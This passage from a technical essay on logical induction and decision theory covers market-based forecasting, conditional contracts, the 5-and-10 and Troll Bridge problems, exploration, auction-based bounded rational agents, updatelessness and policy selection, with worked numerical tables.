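and when it does not, wᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − price). This is Bayes' rule, with each trader as a hypothesis and its wealth as the hypothesis's probability.

Suppose A always forecasts 90 per cent and starts with two thirds of the money, while B always forecasts 30 per cent and starts with the rest. The opening price is again 70 cents, though the numbers of shares differ from those in the toy market.

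| Outcomes so far | A's wealth | B's wealth | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.7% | 33.3% | 70.0 cents |
| true | 85.7% | 14.3% | 81.4 cents |
| true, true | 94.7% | 5.3% | 86.8 cents |
| true, true, true | 98.2% | 1.8% | 88.9 cents |
| true, true, true, false | 88.5% | 11.5% | 83.1 cents |

Neither trader ever changes its forecast, so the price moves only because money passes between them. It cannot exceed 90 cents, because neither trader forecasts a probability above 90%. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders with random forecasts. After an event happened in 10 of 15 rounds, most of the wealth belonged to traders with forecasts near two thirds.

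They also prove a bound that holds after any number of rounds and for any sequence of outcomes. A forecast's score is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and lower totals are better. The market's total is at most ln(1/wᵢ) higher than trader i's, where wᵢ is the trader's starting share of the money. This limit is ln 3, or about 1.1, for B and about 69 for a trader that starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the money.

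Logical induction has no comparable bound for a given day, because late settlement keeps the market from reassigning wealth after each round.

### Trading programs and pricing programs

Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, studies a related contest between a trading program and a program that generates prices. For every trading program that always returns an exact rational position, he constructs a computable sequence of prices on which it loses whenever it holds a position. The price program runs the trader's code and then moves the price against its position. Suppose that a trader holds one share in the first period, sells one short in the second, and then stops. With moves of 10 per cent, the prices are 100, 90, 99 and 108.9, and the trader loses 10 and then 9.

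Conversely, given a price program whose prices change at every step, one can write a trader that runs the program and profits every time. Svozil presents his constructions as restatements of known arguments and stresses that two programs cannot both respond last.

In logical induction, too, the market sets its prices after the traders have chosen their strategies, but its task is harder in two ways. Svozil's prices can move freely, while a share in a provable sentence must eventually be worth $1. His prices also defeat one chosen trader but may let another profit, whereas a logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader at once. It can do so because its prices take more time to compute than any efficient trader has.

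### Running time and speed of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for the algorithm. The running time depends on the orders in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers, and they leave both orders open. They describe a trade-off between how long a day's prices take to compute and how soon prices approach their final values, but leave it to others to quantify. No method can make the waiting time for every theorem computable, by the argument about provability in the previous section. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

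A Python implementation of the algorithm shows why it is slow. Pricing 20 sentences to the nearest cent involves more than 10⁴⁰ possible price lists, and for each list the program checks every combination of true and false, about a million in all. The budgeter adds to the running time because it writes out a separate part of its formula for each world. Instead of enumerating all trading programs, the implementation has the user supply a new trader each day, because testing would otherwise be impractical. It works as intended on a tiny problem, where the only trader buys below 80 cents and sells above, and the search returns a price of exactly 4/5.

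Some of this computation is avoidable. The market maker considers every assignment of truth values, so its worst case can be found one sentence at a time, without listing the combinations. The budgeter cannot use this shortcut, because it must find the worst world among only those consistent with what has been proven. In general, this is as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula can be true, for which no fast method is known.

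The market maker's search is easy when there is only one price to find. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys a family of methods that go back to Vovk, Takemura and Shafer in 2005. A forecaster predicts a series of yes-or-no events and learns each outcome before the next prediction. Past errors determine a continuous function S(p), which plays the role of the combined order. If S(1) is zero or positive, the forecast is 1. If S(0) is zero or negative, the forecast is 0. Otherwise S crosses zero in between, and the forecaster finds the crossing by repeatedly halving the interval. In the toy market, seven halvings find the price to within a cent. For a fixed set of tests, the average error after T rounds is at most a constant divided by √T.

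A method can score well on such tests without much insight. In Perdomo and Recht's simplest example, the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, and the method predicts that each outcome will repeat the one before. After T rounds, the two averages differ by at most 1/T. But if the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, every forecast after the first is wrong. A trader that bet on the alternation could win every round, so a market that this trader couldn't exploit would need different prices. Logical inductors avoid this weakness by including every efficient trader, which is why they need the enormous list of traders.

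Halving an interval does not work for many prices at once. *Defensive Generation* (2026) handles forecasts with many dimensions using recent algorithms for "expected variational inequalities". These algorithms find a probability distribution over forecasts that meets the condition on average, rather than a single forecast that meets it exactly, in time polynomial in the number of dimensions. A market maker that used them would have to draw its prices at random, which the proof for logical inductors does not cover. It also would not change the computation needed for the budgeter and the trader list.

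Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) focus mainly on the trader list in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, which proposes markets as a general design for learning systems and cites logical induction as a precedent. In their basic design, simple programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, then collects any reward and the next winner's bid. The programs' wealths are the trained parameters. They prove that such a market can reproduce the calculations of a standard neural network if the wealth belongs to programs that carry the network's weights. However, the proof assigns the wealth by hand and does not show that bidding would ever produce this distribution.

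Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that searching blindly through large classes of even simple programs is inefficient. Ordinary neural network training calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, while a market depends on a better program turning up on the list. They suggest combining the two methods, or filling the market with language models instead of arbitrary programs. They say the most pressing theoretical needs include results on when such markets converge and whether they give the best program a fair chance.

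## Choosing actions by market prices

The simplest way for an agent to act on a logical inductor is to use market prices to calculate the expected utility of each available action, conditional on taking it, and then take the action with the highest value. The market trades only sentences that are true or false, so the agent has to combine many prices to get an expected utility. If utility U lies between 0 and 1, on day n the agent averages the prices of the n sentences "U is greater than 0", "U is greater than 1/n", and so on up to "U is greater than (n − 1)/n". For example, if U is certain to be 0.5, five of the ten sentences on day 10 are worth $1 and the others nothing, so the average is 0.5. The rounding error is at most 1/n.

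The agent also needs each of these prices on the condition that it takes a given action. That is where the trouble starts.

### Conditional contracts

A conditional contract is a bet on one sentence that becomes void if a second sentence turns out false. The market does not offer such contracts, but a trader can build one from ordinary shares. To bet on φ on the condition ψ, Garrabrant and colleagues have the trader buy one share of "φ and ψ" and sell

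P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ)

shares of ψ. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents and ψ costs 40 cents. The trader then sells 0.75 shares of ψ, which brings in exactly the 30 cents it spent.

| ψ | φ | One share of "φ and ψ" | Debt on 0.75 shares of ψ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $1.00 | −$0.75 | +$0.25 |
| true | false | $0 | −$0.75 | −$0.75 |
| false | either | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If ψ is true, the trader is in the same position as if it had bought φ for 75 cents, and if ψ is false, it neither gains nor loses. The market's probability for φ given ψ is therefore 0.75. On some days "φ and ψ" may inconsistently cost more than ψ alone, so the definition caps the conditional probability at 1. If ψ costs nothing, the ratio of the two prices is undefined.

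Garrabrant and colleagues use these contracts to prove that conditioning preserves the logical induction criterion. Replacing each sentence's price with its price given ψ produces a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. The proof converts any trader that could exploit the conditional prices into one that exploits the original market by buying conditional contracts.

This theorem guarantees nothing about the conditional prices when ψ is false. Once the deductive process refutes ψ, no world is consistent with the enlarged theory, so no trader can make unlimited plausible gains and any conditional prices satisfy the logical induction criterion. But an agent that compares several actions needs prices conditional on the actions it won't take, and those conditions are false.

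### Five and ten

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) credits Scott Garrabrant with pointing out in 2017 that this stops an agent from simply maximising expected utility according to a logical inductor's prices. In his example, the agent can take either 5 or 10, and its utility is the number it takes divided by ten. It takes 5 if the market's expected utility is higher given 5 than given 10, and otherwise takes 10. Ideally, it would learn to take 10.

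Garrabrant describes a market in which it never does. One trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts, which keeps the two estimates at the values below.

| Action | Market's estimate | Actual utility | What happens to the contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | they settle at the right price |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | they become void |

The agent takes 5 because 0.5 is more than 0. The rich trader was right about 5, and its absurd bets about 10 cost it nothing, so it has all its money back the next day and can do the same again. Other traders may know that 10 would be worth 1, but they can't earn anything from this knowledge, because their contracts become void too. (The example assumes that the deductive process settles each day's action and utility by the following day. If it takes longer, the trader can use the same trick on a sparser series of days.)

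The example shows that some logical inductors mislead the agent, but not that all of them do. One reader asked whether a single dominant trader was representative of the difficulty. The reply was that these markets are hard to analyse in detail, so researchers often have to consider the worst case, and that failures found this way probably correspond to real ones. The same reader suggested giving money to traders who bet that every action has some minimum probability. This wouldn't help, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes 10 on some days, regardless of the probability the market assigns to that action.

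### Exploration and other repairs

The obvious fix is to make the agent sometimes take 10. Under epsilon exploration, an agent takes every action with at least some small probability ε. Garrabrant's version uses the market as its source of randomness. If the price of "the agent takes 10" is below ε, the agent takes 10, and it does the same for 5. Otherwise it compares expected utilities. A price near 0 or 1 for either action would therefore be wrong, and the agent ends up trying both actions on days that traders can't predict. When it takes 10, the rich trader loses money on its false estimate, and eventually it can no longer control the price. The agent then takes 10 on all but about a fraction ε of days.

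Exploration is dangerous if an action can do lasting damage. An agent that takes a harmful action with probability 0.001 at each decision has about a 63 per cent chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 decisions. Demski (2021) points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that if one of the options were a button that destroys the world, the agent would eventually press it.

Sam Eisenstat, who worked on these problems with Garrabrant and Demski, replied that the 5-and-10 case does not need exploration. He would require the market's prices to obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day, and to give probability 1 to anything already proven. Utility is defined as the action divided by ten, so there is a short proof that if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1. The share "the agent takes 10 and its utility is not 1" is then worthless. As long as the price of "the agent takes 10"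 is above zero, the expected utility given 10 must therefore be 1, and a trader cannot hold it at zero however much money it has.

This solves the example but not the general problem. As Eisenstat himself noted, the purpose of using a logical inductor is to handle decisions where the agent cannot prove what each action would lead to and has to generalise from experience. The 5-and-10 case is only a simple illustration of such decisions.

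In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposes giving every trader a possible action as an extra input. The traders submit separate orders for each action, and the market computes separate prices for each. Once the agent has acted, only the orders for the action it took affect the traders' wealth. A trader with a good general model of how actions lead to results would do well and could also make useful predictions about the alternatives. But a trader can just as easily give accurate predictions for 5 and nonsense for 10, and it will never lose wealth for the nonsense if the agent always takes 5. Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to have this flaw and offers it only as a natural baseline.

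### When the market is the predictor

Another drawback of exploration is that it gives the agent two ways of taking the same action. The agent may take 10 because 10 looks best or because its exploration rule requires it, and the second case is harder to predict. This matters whenever the agent's reward depends on a prediction. The classic case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people who leave a visible $1,000 on the table.

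In Garrabrant's variant, the market itself is the predictor. The agent again takes 5 or 10, but its utility is now

(action + 100 × price of "the agent takes 5") / 1000.

An agent that always takes 5 eventually faces a price of $1 and earns (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105 a day. One that always takes 10 eventually faces a price of zero and earns 10/1000 = 0.010 a day. Agents that take 5 therefore do far better. But the market sets the price before the agent acts, and the price does not depend on whether the agent will explore that day.

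| Price of "the agent takes 5" | Utility of taking 5 | Utility of taking 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 cents | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 50 cents | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| 1 cent | 0.006 | 0.011 |

At every price, taking 10 pays 0.005 more than taking 5. An agent that usually takes 5 starts in the top row. On the rare days when it explores, it discovers this difference, so it learns to take 10. Market prices then adjust to reflect the new behavior, and the agent ends up in the bottom row with about a tenth of its former income.

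The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agent's opponent has about as much computing power as the agent and tries to copy its choice. If they start by cooperating, the opponent cannot foresee the agent's random defections, so the agent gets more from them than from cooperating and learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection.

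The agent's choice of 10 is defensible, because on any given day the price is already fixed and taking 10 yields more. But if the agent could bind itself before the price was set, it would commit to taking 5, so it is not reflectively consistent.

The trap depends on the predictor knowing no more than the agent does. A much more powerful predictor could work out when the agent will explore. The agent would then earn about 0.105 when it explored by taking 5 and 0.010 when it explored by taking 10, so it would learn to take 5. Even such a predictor doesn't help an agent that already knows a relevant fact the predictor doesn't, but that problem comes from learning, not exploration.

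### Counterfactual and conditional expectations

The agent could replace conditional prices with separate, counterfactual estimates of what would happen if it took each action, as causal decision theory does. Demski argues that these estimates have to equal the conditional ones, because otherwise a bookmaker could offer the agent a set of bets that guarantees it a loss.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will take some action. It expects to get $4 conditional on taking it, but its counterfactual estimate is $10. Shortly before the decision, a bookmaker offers it a contract. If the agent takes the action, the contract pays $10 minus whatever the agent actually gets. Otherwise, it pays nothing. The agent values this contract at 0.2 × (10 − 4) = $1.20, so it buys it for $1.

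When the agent chooses, it evaluates its options by its counterfactual estimates. It expects the contract to pay 10 − 10 = $0 if it takes the action, and the contract is void if it does anything else. The contract now looks worthless, so the agent will sell it back for 50 cents. Whatever it does, it loses 50 cents to a bookmaker who knew only the agent's estimates.

The bookmaker can't do this with an action that the agent is certain it won't take, because the contract is worthless from the start. An agent that always knew what it was about to do could therefore hold any beliefs about the alternatives. One reply is that agents seldom know this. A logical inductor, for example, is generally uncertain about its own prices and so about which action they will favour.

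The argument is also weaker if the agent is uncertain only because it sometimes explores. The contract then gets its value from the days when exploration forces the action. The agent may still hold the contract on those days, so the bookmaker has no sure profit. I think the argument is convincing for actions the agent seriously considers and weak for those it takes only by accident. The bookmaker's profit also shrinks as the action becomes less likely. At a probability of 1 per cent, the contract above is worth only 6 cents.

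### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post presenting results by Eisenstat, gives a case in which an agent that uses conditional expectations directly turns down a good outcome for no good reason. This is a problem for going back to conditional expectations, which seems the simplest option if the argument is right.

The agent can cross a bridge guarded by a troll. It gets +10 if it crosses safely, 0 if it does not cross, and −10 if the troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it. The troll does this only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason".

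The agent is certain of everything that its logic proves, and it normally takes the action with the higher conditional expectation. But it also follows a "chicken rule", which makes it cross if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. Without this rule, the agent might become certain that it won't cross, and its expectation given crossing would then be undefined. The troll counts the chicken rule as a dumb reason to cross.

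The agent stays, which is surprising, since it would be crossing because crossing looks best, and the troll doesn't mind that. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which applies to theories strong enough to describe their own proofs. If such a theory can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Here, S is the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that S is provable and that the agent crosses.
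2. The agent is certain of S, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better, so it must have crossed under the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent can follow this proof, so it becomes certain that crossing would lead to the explosion, and it does not cross. The size of the payoffs makes no difference. If the explosion had a payoff of only -0.000001, the agent would still refuse to cross for +10, however confident it was that its logic was sound.

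Some readers found this reasoning sensible. A similar proof applies to an agent that crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good, with a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. To cross, such an agent would in effect have to prove that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so the agent is right to be wary. The post's author replied with a comparison to chess. A player considering an unusual move should work out its consequences, and not reject it on the grounds that only a madman would play it.

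According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor behaves even more strangely, because it may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, and then stop when it finds the proof. The post does not prove this, and one commenter doubted it, asking what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the initial money wanted the agent to cross. The reply was that this trader could not keep the agent crossing if prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears. Eisenstat's repair for the 5-and-10 case requires prices to jump in this way, so the rule that prevents a rich trader from making the agent give up the 10 also prevents one from getting it to cross the bridge.

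Demski thinks the solution is for counterfactual expectations to equal conditional ones without being computed from them. Suppose the agent's counterfactual estimate for crossing is +10 and does not automatically respond to proofs. Then even if S were provable, the agent might still cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The second step of the proof therefore fails, and S is not provable. The conditional expectation can then also be +10, so the bookmaker has no difference between the two expectations to exploit.

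We still need to explain why the two estimates would agree in practice. Traders could buy and sell claims about what would happen under each action, but in an example from Demski, this appears to reward the wrong trader. In a small version of Newcomb's problem, one box contains $1, and the other contains $10 only if a perfect predictor expects the agent to leave the $1 behind. The market assigns equal probability to the agent taking one box and taking two.

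| Trader | Predicted gain from one box | Predicted gain from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| treats the prediction as fixed | $5 | $6 |
| expects the prediction to match the choice | $10 | $1 |

The second trader is right about whichever action the agent takes. But suppose the agent takes one box and finds $10, and the first trader has most of the money. The market price will then imply that taking both boxes would have brought $11. No later event can refute this, so the second trader's bet that taking both would bring $1 is probably permanently lost. Conditional contracts would have voided that bet, and the second trader would have made money from the bet on one box.

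Ordinary conditional contracts would not work, however, because their prices respond to proofs immediately. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion makes the share "the agent crosses and survives" worthless, which makes the contract built from it worthless too. Demski would need a contract that refunds the buyer when its condition fails but is not built from such shares, and he had not worked out how to construct one when he wrote the post. The proposal also would not make an agent updateless, so it does not address counterfactual mugging.

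### Auctioning the decision

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid estimates for untaken actions. Their boundedly rational inductive agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and holds an auction for each decision. The bidders are programs that recommend an action and promise a reward, and none can bid more than it owns. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid, and receives the actual reward.

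Every bidder also gets a small allowance. In one version, bidder i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. Each bidder's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always afford another try. But the agent pays out less each round, and its payments over the first million rounds total only about 24.

The auction is one way to meet a more general standard, which has two parts:

- The agent must not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
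- If a bidder keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested its advice and found it wanting. On those tests, the bidder's rewards must fall short of its promises by an amount that grows without limit.

In the 5-and-10 case, a rich bidder may recommend 5 and bid 0.5 every time. Unlike the rich trader in Garrabrant's market, it cannot bet against 10. A rival that recommends 10 only has to save a little more than 0.5 to win one round. It then receives 1 and can outbid the rich bidder from then on. With the above allowances, saving enough takes about four rounds if the rival is second on the list, but about 3 × 10²¹ rounds if it is tenth. The standard allows such delays because it concerns only the long run.

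More generally, suppose an efficient program can identify an option that always yields at least L when the agent takes it, and can compute L. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of L. The agent therefore learns to take 10, and it learns to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is reliable.

The theorem also covers a decision problem in which an agent with perfect logical knowledge would always want the option it was not going to pick. The first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first and 0 otherwise. A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this problem because it does not need to know what the untaken option would have paid. A bidder that recommends the first option and promises 0.5 always delivers that amount, while any bidder that recommends the second gets 0. The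 agent therefore learns to take the first option almost every time.

The auction does not help the agent when the market is the predictor. If the bidders can see the price p of "the agent takes 5" before they bid, the advice to take 10 is certain to bring (10 + 100p)/1000, which is more than taking 5 can bring at that price. By the same theorem, the agent must then take 10 almost every time, and if the price comes to reflect this, the agent earns 0.010 a day.

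Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where many other learning methods always end in defection. But they can also settle on almost any other pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could secure on its own, so the standard doesn't guarantee cooperation.

The agent is designed to ignore how today's choice affects later decisions. In the market of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, by contrast, the winner of one round collects the next winner's bid, so it gains by leaving the agent in a good position. The auction takes only slightly more computing time than the bidders are allowed.

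The auction also produces no probabilities for mathematical sentences, so an updateless agent could not use it as a prior. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stricter standard could make the agent's estimates as coherent as a logical inductor's prices. The agent would also refuse to pay in a repeated counterlogical mugging, because it auctions each decision only after Omega has announced the digit, and the bidder who advises refusing always keeps its promise that the agent will lose nothing.

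## How learning logical facts undoes earlier commitments

An agent that acts on a logical inductor's newest prices refuses Omega for the same reason as the auction agent: it already knows the digit when it decides. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) presents a problem that isolates this fault. The predictor in that problem can foresee when the agent will explore, so the agent fails only because of what it has learned.

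### A bit that only the agent knows

Each day the agent takes 5 or 10, and a fair coin sets a bit b to 0 or 1. The agent knows b before it acts. The predictor doesn't, but it can work out exactly what the agent would do for either value. The agent's utility is

(action + 100 × b × predicted chance of taking 5 if b = 0) / 1000.

The large reward is available only when b = 1, and it depends on what the agent would have done if b had been 0.

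Garrabrant builds this from two logical inductors. The agent's inductor receives each bit on time. The predictor's inductor is much more powerful but receives the bits after a very long delay. It cannot calculate them in the meantime, because arithmetic neither proves nor refutes the sentences that stand for them, so it still gives today's bit a probability of one half.

The agent has four possible policies.

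| If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Utility when b = 0 | Utility when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take 5 | take 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| take 5 | take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.0550 |
| take 10 | take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| take 10 | take 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that learns from experience ends up always taking 10, because taking 10 instead of 5 adds 0.005 whether b is 1 or 0. When b = 1, the prediction is about a situation the agent is not in, so the gain is the same whatever the prediction is. When b = 0, the formula multiplies the prediction by zero. The predictor correctly predicts that the agent will take 10 when b = 0, so the agent does not get the large reward.

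The agent would do better if it couldn't see the bit. It would then expect (5 + 50)/1000 = 0.055 from a habit of taking 5 and 0.010 from a habit of taking 10, and because the predictor is so strong, it would learn to take 5. Seeing the bit therefore lowers its expected payoff by 0.045 a day. Yet the best policy in the table uses the bit, and earns 0.0025 more than the agent could without seeing it. The agent does worse because it chooses its action after seeing the bit, not because the information itself is harmful.

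An agent that has not yet seen tomorrow's bit, but knows it will take 10 either way, would like to commit to taking 5, so it lacks reflective consistency. Garrabrant admits the problem looks contrived but points out that the same need to keep secrets arises all the time, for example in poker.

The problem is a version of Omega's offer with different stakes. When b = 0, the agent gives up 5 units so that it would have received 100 if b had been 1. If the agent's prior gives b = 1 a probability of q, giving up the 5 units is worth

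100q − 5(1 − q) = 105q − 5,

which is positive whenever q is above 1/21. The bit takes q from one half to 0 or 1 in a single step. When a mathematical fact takes the place of the bit, the probability can move gradually.

### A commitment that fades with the price

In the counterlogical mugging with stakes of $100 and $10, the policy of paying is worth 110p − 10 dollars, as before, where p is now the market price of the parity for which Omega would pay out.

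| Price of the favourable parity | Value of the paying policy |
|---|---|
| 50 cents | +$45.00 |
| 30 cents | +$23.00 |
| 10 cents | +$1.00 |
| 5 cents | −$4.50 |
| 0 cents | −$10.00 |

An agent that recalculates every day stops intending to pay once the price falls below 1/11 of a dollar, or about 9 cents, which may happen long before anyone proves anything about the digit. A larger reward only delays this. With Nesov's original stakes of $10,000 and $100, the agent stops intending to pay once the price falls below about 1 cent.

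The price of the favourable parity can fall without any new observation, because a trader that has calculated the digit will sell shares in that parity even if the deductive process has not yet reached a proof. An agent can't avoid learning the digit as easily as it can avoid looking at a coin, because the same market prices every other sentence it needs. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) describes thinking longer as a kind of updating, which an updateless agent is supposed to avoid.

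The agent's changing opinion can also cost it money. Suppose that when the sentence's price is 50 cents, the agent pays a lawyer $1 for a contract that forces it to pay Omega. When the price reaches 5 cents, the contract is worth −$4.50, so the agent pays another $1 to cancel it. If the digit is unfavourable, the agent has lost $2. If the digit is favourable, Omega foresees that the agent would have cancelled the contract in the other case and withholds the $100, so the agent has lost $1. To avoid these losses, the early agent needs a contract that its later self can't cancel.

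Prices need not move in one direction either. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski considered a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, and asked how many rules of thumb for testing primes the agent should apply before it judges the gamble. For example, suppose Omega picks a random number near ten billion. Omega asks the agent for $10 if the number is not prime, and pays the agent $100 if the number is prime and the agent would have paid the $10 otherwise. About one number in 23 of this size is prime.

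| What the agent has found so far | Chance that the number is prime | Value of the paying policy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4.3% | −$5.22 |
| 2 does not divide it | 8.7% | −$0.45 |
| 3 does not divide it | 13.0% | +$4.33 |
| 5 does not divide it | 16.3% | +$7.91 |
| 7 does not divide it | 19.0% | +$10.90 |
| 11 divides it | 0% | −$10.00 |

After five short divisions, the agent has switched from refusing to pay to paying, then back to refusing. Each row is a reasonable state of partial knowledge, and nothing in the mathematics determines which one is the agent's prior.

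### Trusting a later self's beliefs but not its choices

An agent may face this conflict even if it trusts its later self. Logical inductors have a property called self-trust. Roughly, conditional on a sentence's price being above 90 cents on some later day, today's market gives the sentence a probability of at least about 90 per cent. So an agent with a logical inductor expects its later prices to be better informed than its present ones.

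But this is trust in the later self's beliefs, and the conflict is about its choices. In the plain $10 bet on a digit's parity, the early agent wants its later self to act on the calculation. In the mugging, it wants its later self to pay whatever the result, even though it considers the calculation equally reliable.

The two selves disagree because the early one still gives weight to the favourable case, where Omega's reward depends on how the agent would respond in the unfavourable case. The later self gives the favourable case no weight. More accurate prices do not help, since they only make the later self more certain that paying will gain it nothing. Instructing the later self always to use its calculations, or always to ignore them, would also fail, because the early agent needs them used in the bet and ignored in the mugging.

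### Delegating to an agent that knows more

An updateless agent can avoid this conflict for ordinary observations by listing its responses in advance. The usual models assume that the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observation, so its reasoning never improves. Before the coin lands, it can work out the best response to heads and to tails, and its later selves only have to look up the answer. In the hidden-bit problem there are two possible inputs and four policies, and the table of averages contains the whole calculation.

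An agent that learns mathematics can't prepare a list of responses to every theorem it might learn, because it hasn't yet worked out what each theorem implies for its payoffs. Demski and Garrabrant note that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, whereas a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities.

The early agent has to choose a program that will do much of its own thinking. This makes logical updatelessness a problem of delegation, in which a weak agent hands control to a stronger one that it does not fully understand. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general difficulty that the first agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides what its successor will be like, but the successor has it in another, because it is much more intelligent. To remain consistent over time, the agent needs a single centre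 of control that is simple enough to run at the beginning and that its far more capable later self will still obey.

The program in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* pays Omega even when it has a proof that the digit is unfavourable. It avoids most of this difficulty because its designer knows which game it will play. An agent facing an open-ended future would have to choose a program that also responds well to offers the agent has never imagined.

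A Bayesian agent can also avoid this problem by going back to its prior. It reached its present beliefs by eliminating possibilities, so it can restore those possibilities and choose a policy as if it had learned nothing. A logical inductor has no fixed prior to restore. Today's prices are not yesterday's prices conditioned on today's proofs, because prices also change as traders calculate and as they win or lose money.

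A universal inductor does have a prior. It is given no theorems, its beliefs form a true probability distribution every day, and it learns only by conditioning. But *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why going back to this prior does not restore ignorance about pi. A short program generates the digits, so a powerful universal inductor assigns high probability to a sequence that starts like pi continuing like pi, even if it doesn't represent the problem as arithmetic.

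Letting the agent learn everything first and then decide what to ignore does not resolve the conflict, because the agent would already know the digit when it decided. If the digit is unfavourable, the agent sees no reason to ignore it, so the same conflict arises one step earlier, in the choice of what to ignore.

### Choosing a policy on an early day

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a way for the agent to delegate to its own later prices. To make decision n, the agent uses two days of the same market:

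1. It takes the prices from an early day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. For example, f(n) could be the logarithm of n.
2. It uses these prices to compare programs that take the prices of day n as input and return an action.
3. It runs the market to day n and lets the chosen program decide what to do with the new prices.

Writing m for the early day f(n), the agent chooses the program π with the highest value of

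E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and the policy for decision x is π ],

where E_m is the expected value according to the prices of day m. The formula refers to an unspecified decision x because n may be such a long number that the market has not yet begun to trade sentences about it. The condition f(x) = m mentions only the much shorter number m. If f is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, day 20 serves for every decision from number 1,048,576 to number 2,097,151. The chosen program can still look up sentences about the true n later.

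Under the proposal, the agent also sometimes picks a program at random, in a way the early market cannot predict, to learn what the alternatives lead to. The set of programs grows slowly, because an agent that picks the best of very many rough estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Slow growth gives a trader time to find the programs with the highest estimates and bet against them if their results regularly fall short. Demski assumes a market that traders with exponential computing time cannot exploit, and he leaves the exact rate of growth open.

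In the hidden-bit problem, an agent that picks its program before it learns the bit can choose "take 5 if b = 0 and 10 if b = 1", which earns 0.0575. In the counterlogical mugging, Demski argues that the agent eventually pays as long as the market can't calculate the digit by day f(n). In the plain bet, the same early prices favour a program that looks up the digit on day n and bets on the winning side.

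This also helps when the agent has more computing power than its predictor. Suppose a predictor fills a box with money if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1,000 behind, but it can run the market only to day g(n), which is earlier than n. By day n the agent can calculate what the predictor has done, so it has an incentive to take the $1,000 as well. If f(n) is sufficiently smaller than g(n), the predictor can work out which program the agent has chosen and respond to it. The best choice is then a program that reliably leaves the $1,000. If the predictor requires only a 95 per cent chance that the agent will leave the money, the agent can choose a program that does so slightly more than 95 per cent of the time.

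A commitment can also protect an agent from blackmail. Suppose an honest and accurate predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck the agent's property, or the agent will pay when it gets the letter. Once the letter has arrived, paying would mean that there has been no disaster, so an agent that uses conditional expectations pays. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent, an agent with a policy of paying gets the letter in the other 99 per cent of cases and loses $990 on average. An agent with a policy of refusing gets the letter only after a disaster and never pays. The disaster is equally likely under both policies, so an agent that chooses its policy early refuses.

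Policy selection does not solve Troll Bridge, the case where an agent's own reasoning leads it not to cross a safe bridge. In Demski's argument, which was only a sketch, the early market eventually finds the proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent stops crossing. This happens as long as f(n) keeps growing, however slowly.

The agent also keeps the program it picked early on. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests that such a program would seldom have reason to replace itself with another fast program, since it could look up what the other program would do and do the same. This would give the agent some consistency over time. A more satisfying agent could keep thinking about which policy to follow without abandoning its commitments, but Demski did not expect his method to provide that.

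### Too early or too late

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because everything depends on f, and the method gives no guidance on choosing it. The early day has to come after the prices have become sensible but before the market learns the fact the agent should treat as open. The table below compares three choices of f, with the logarithm rounded down.

| f(n) | Day used for decision 1,000,000 | First decision that uses prices from day 1,000 |
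|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 19 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹ |
| √n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
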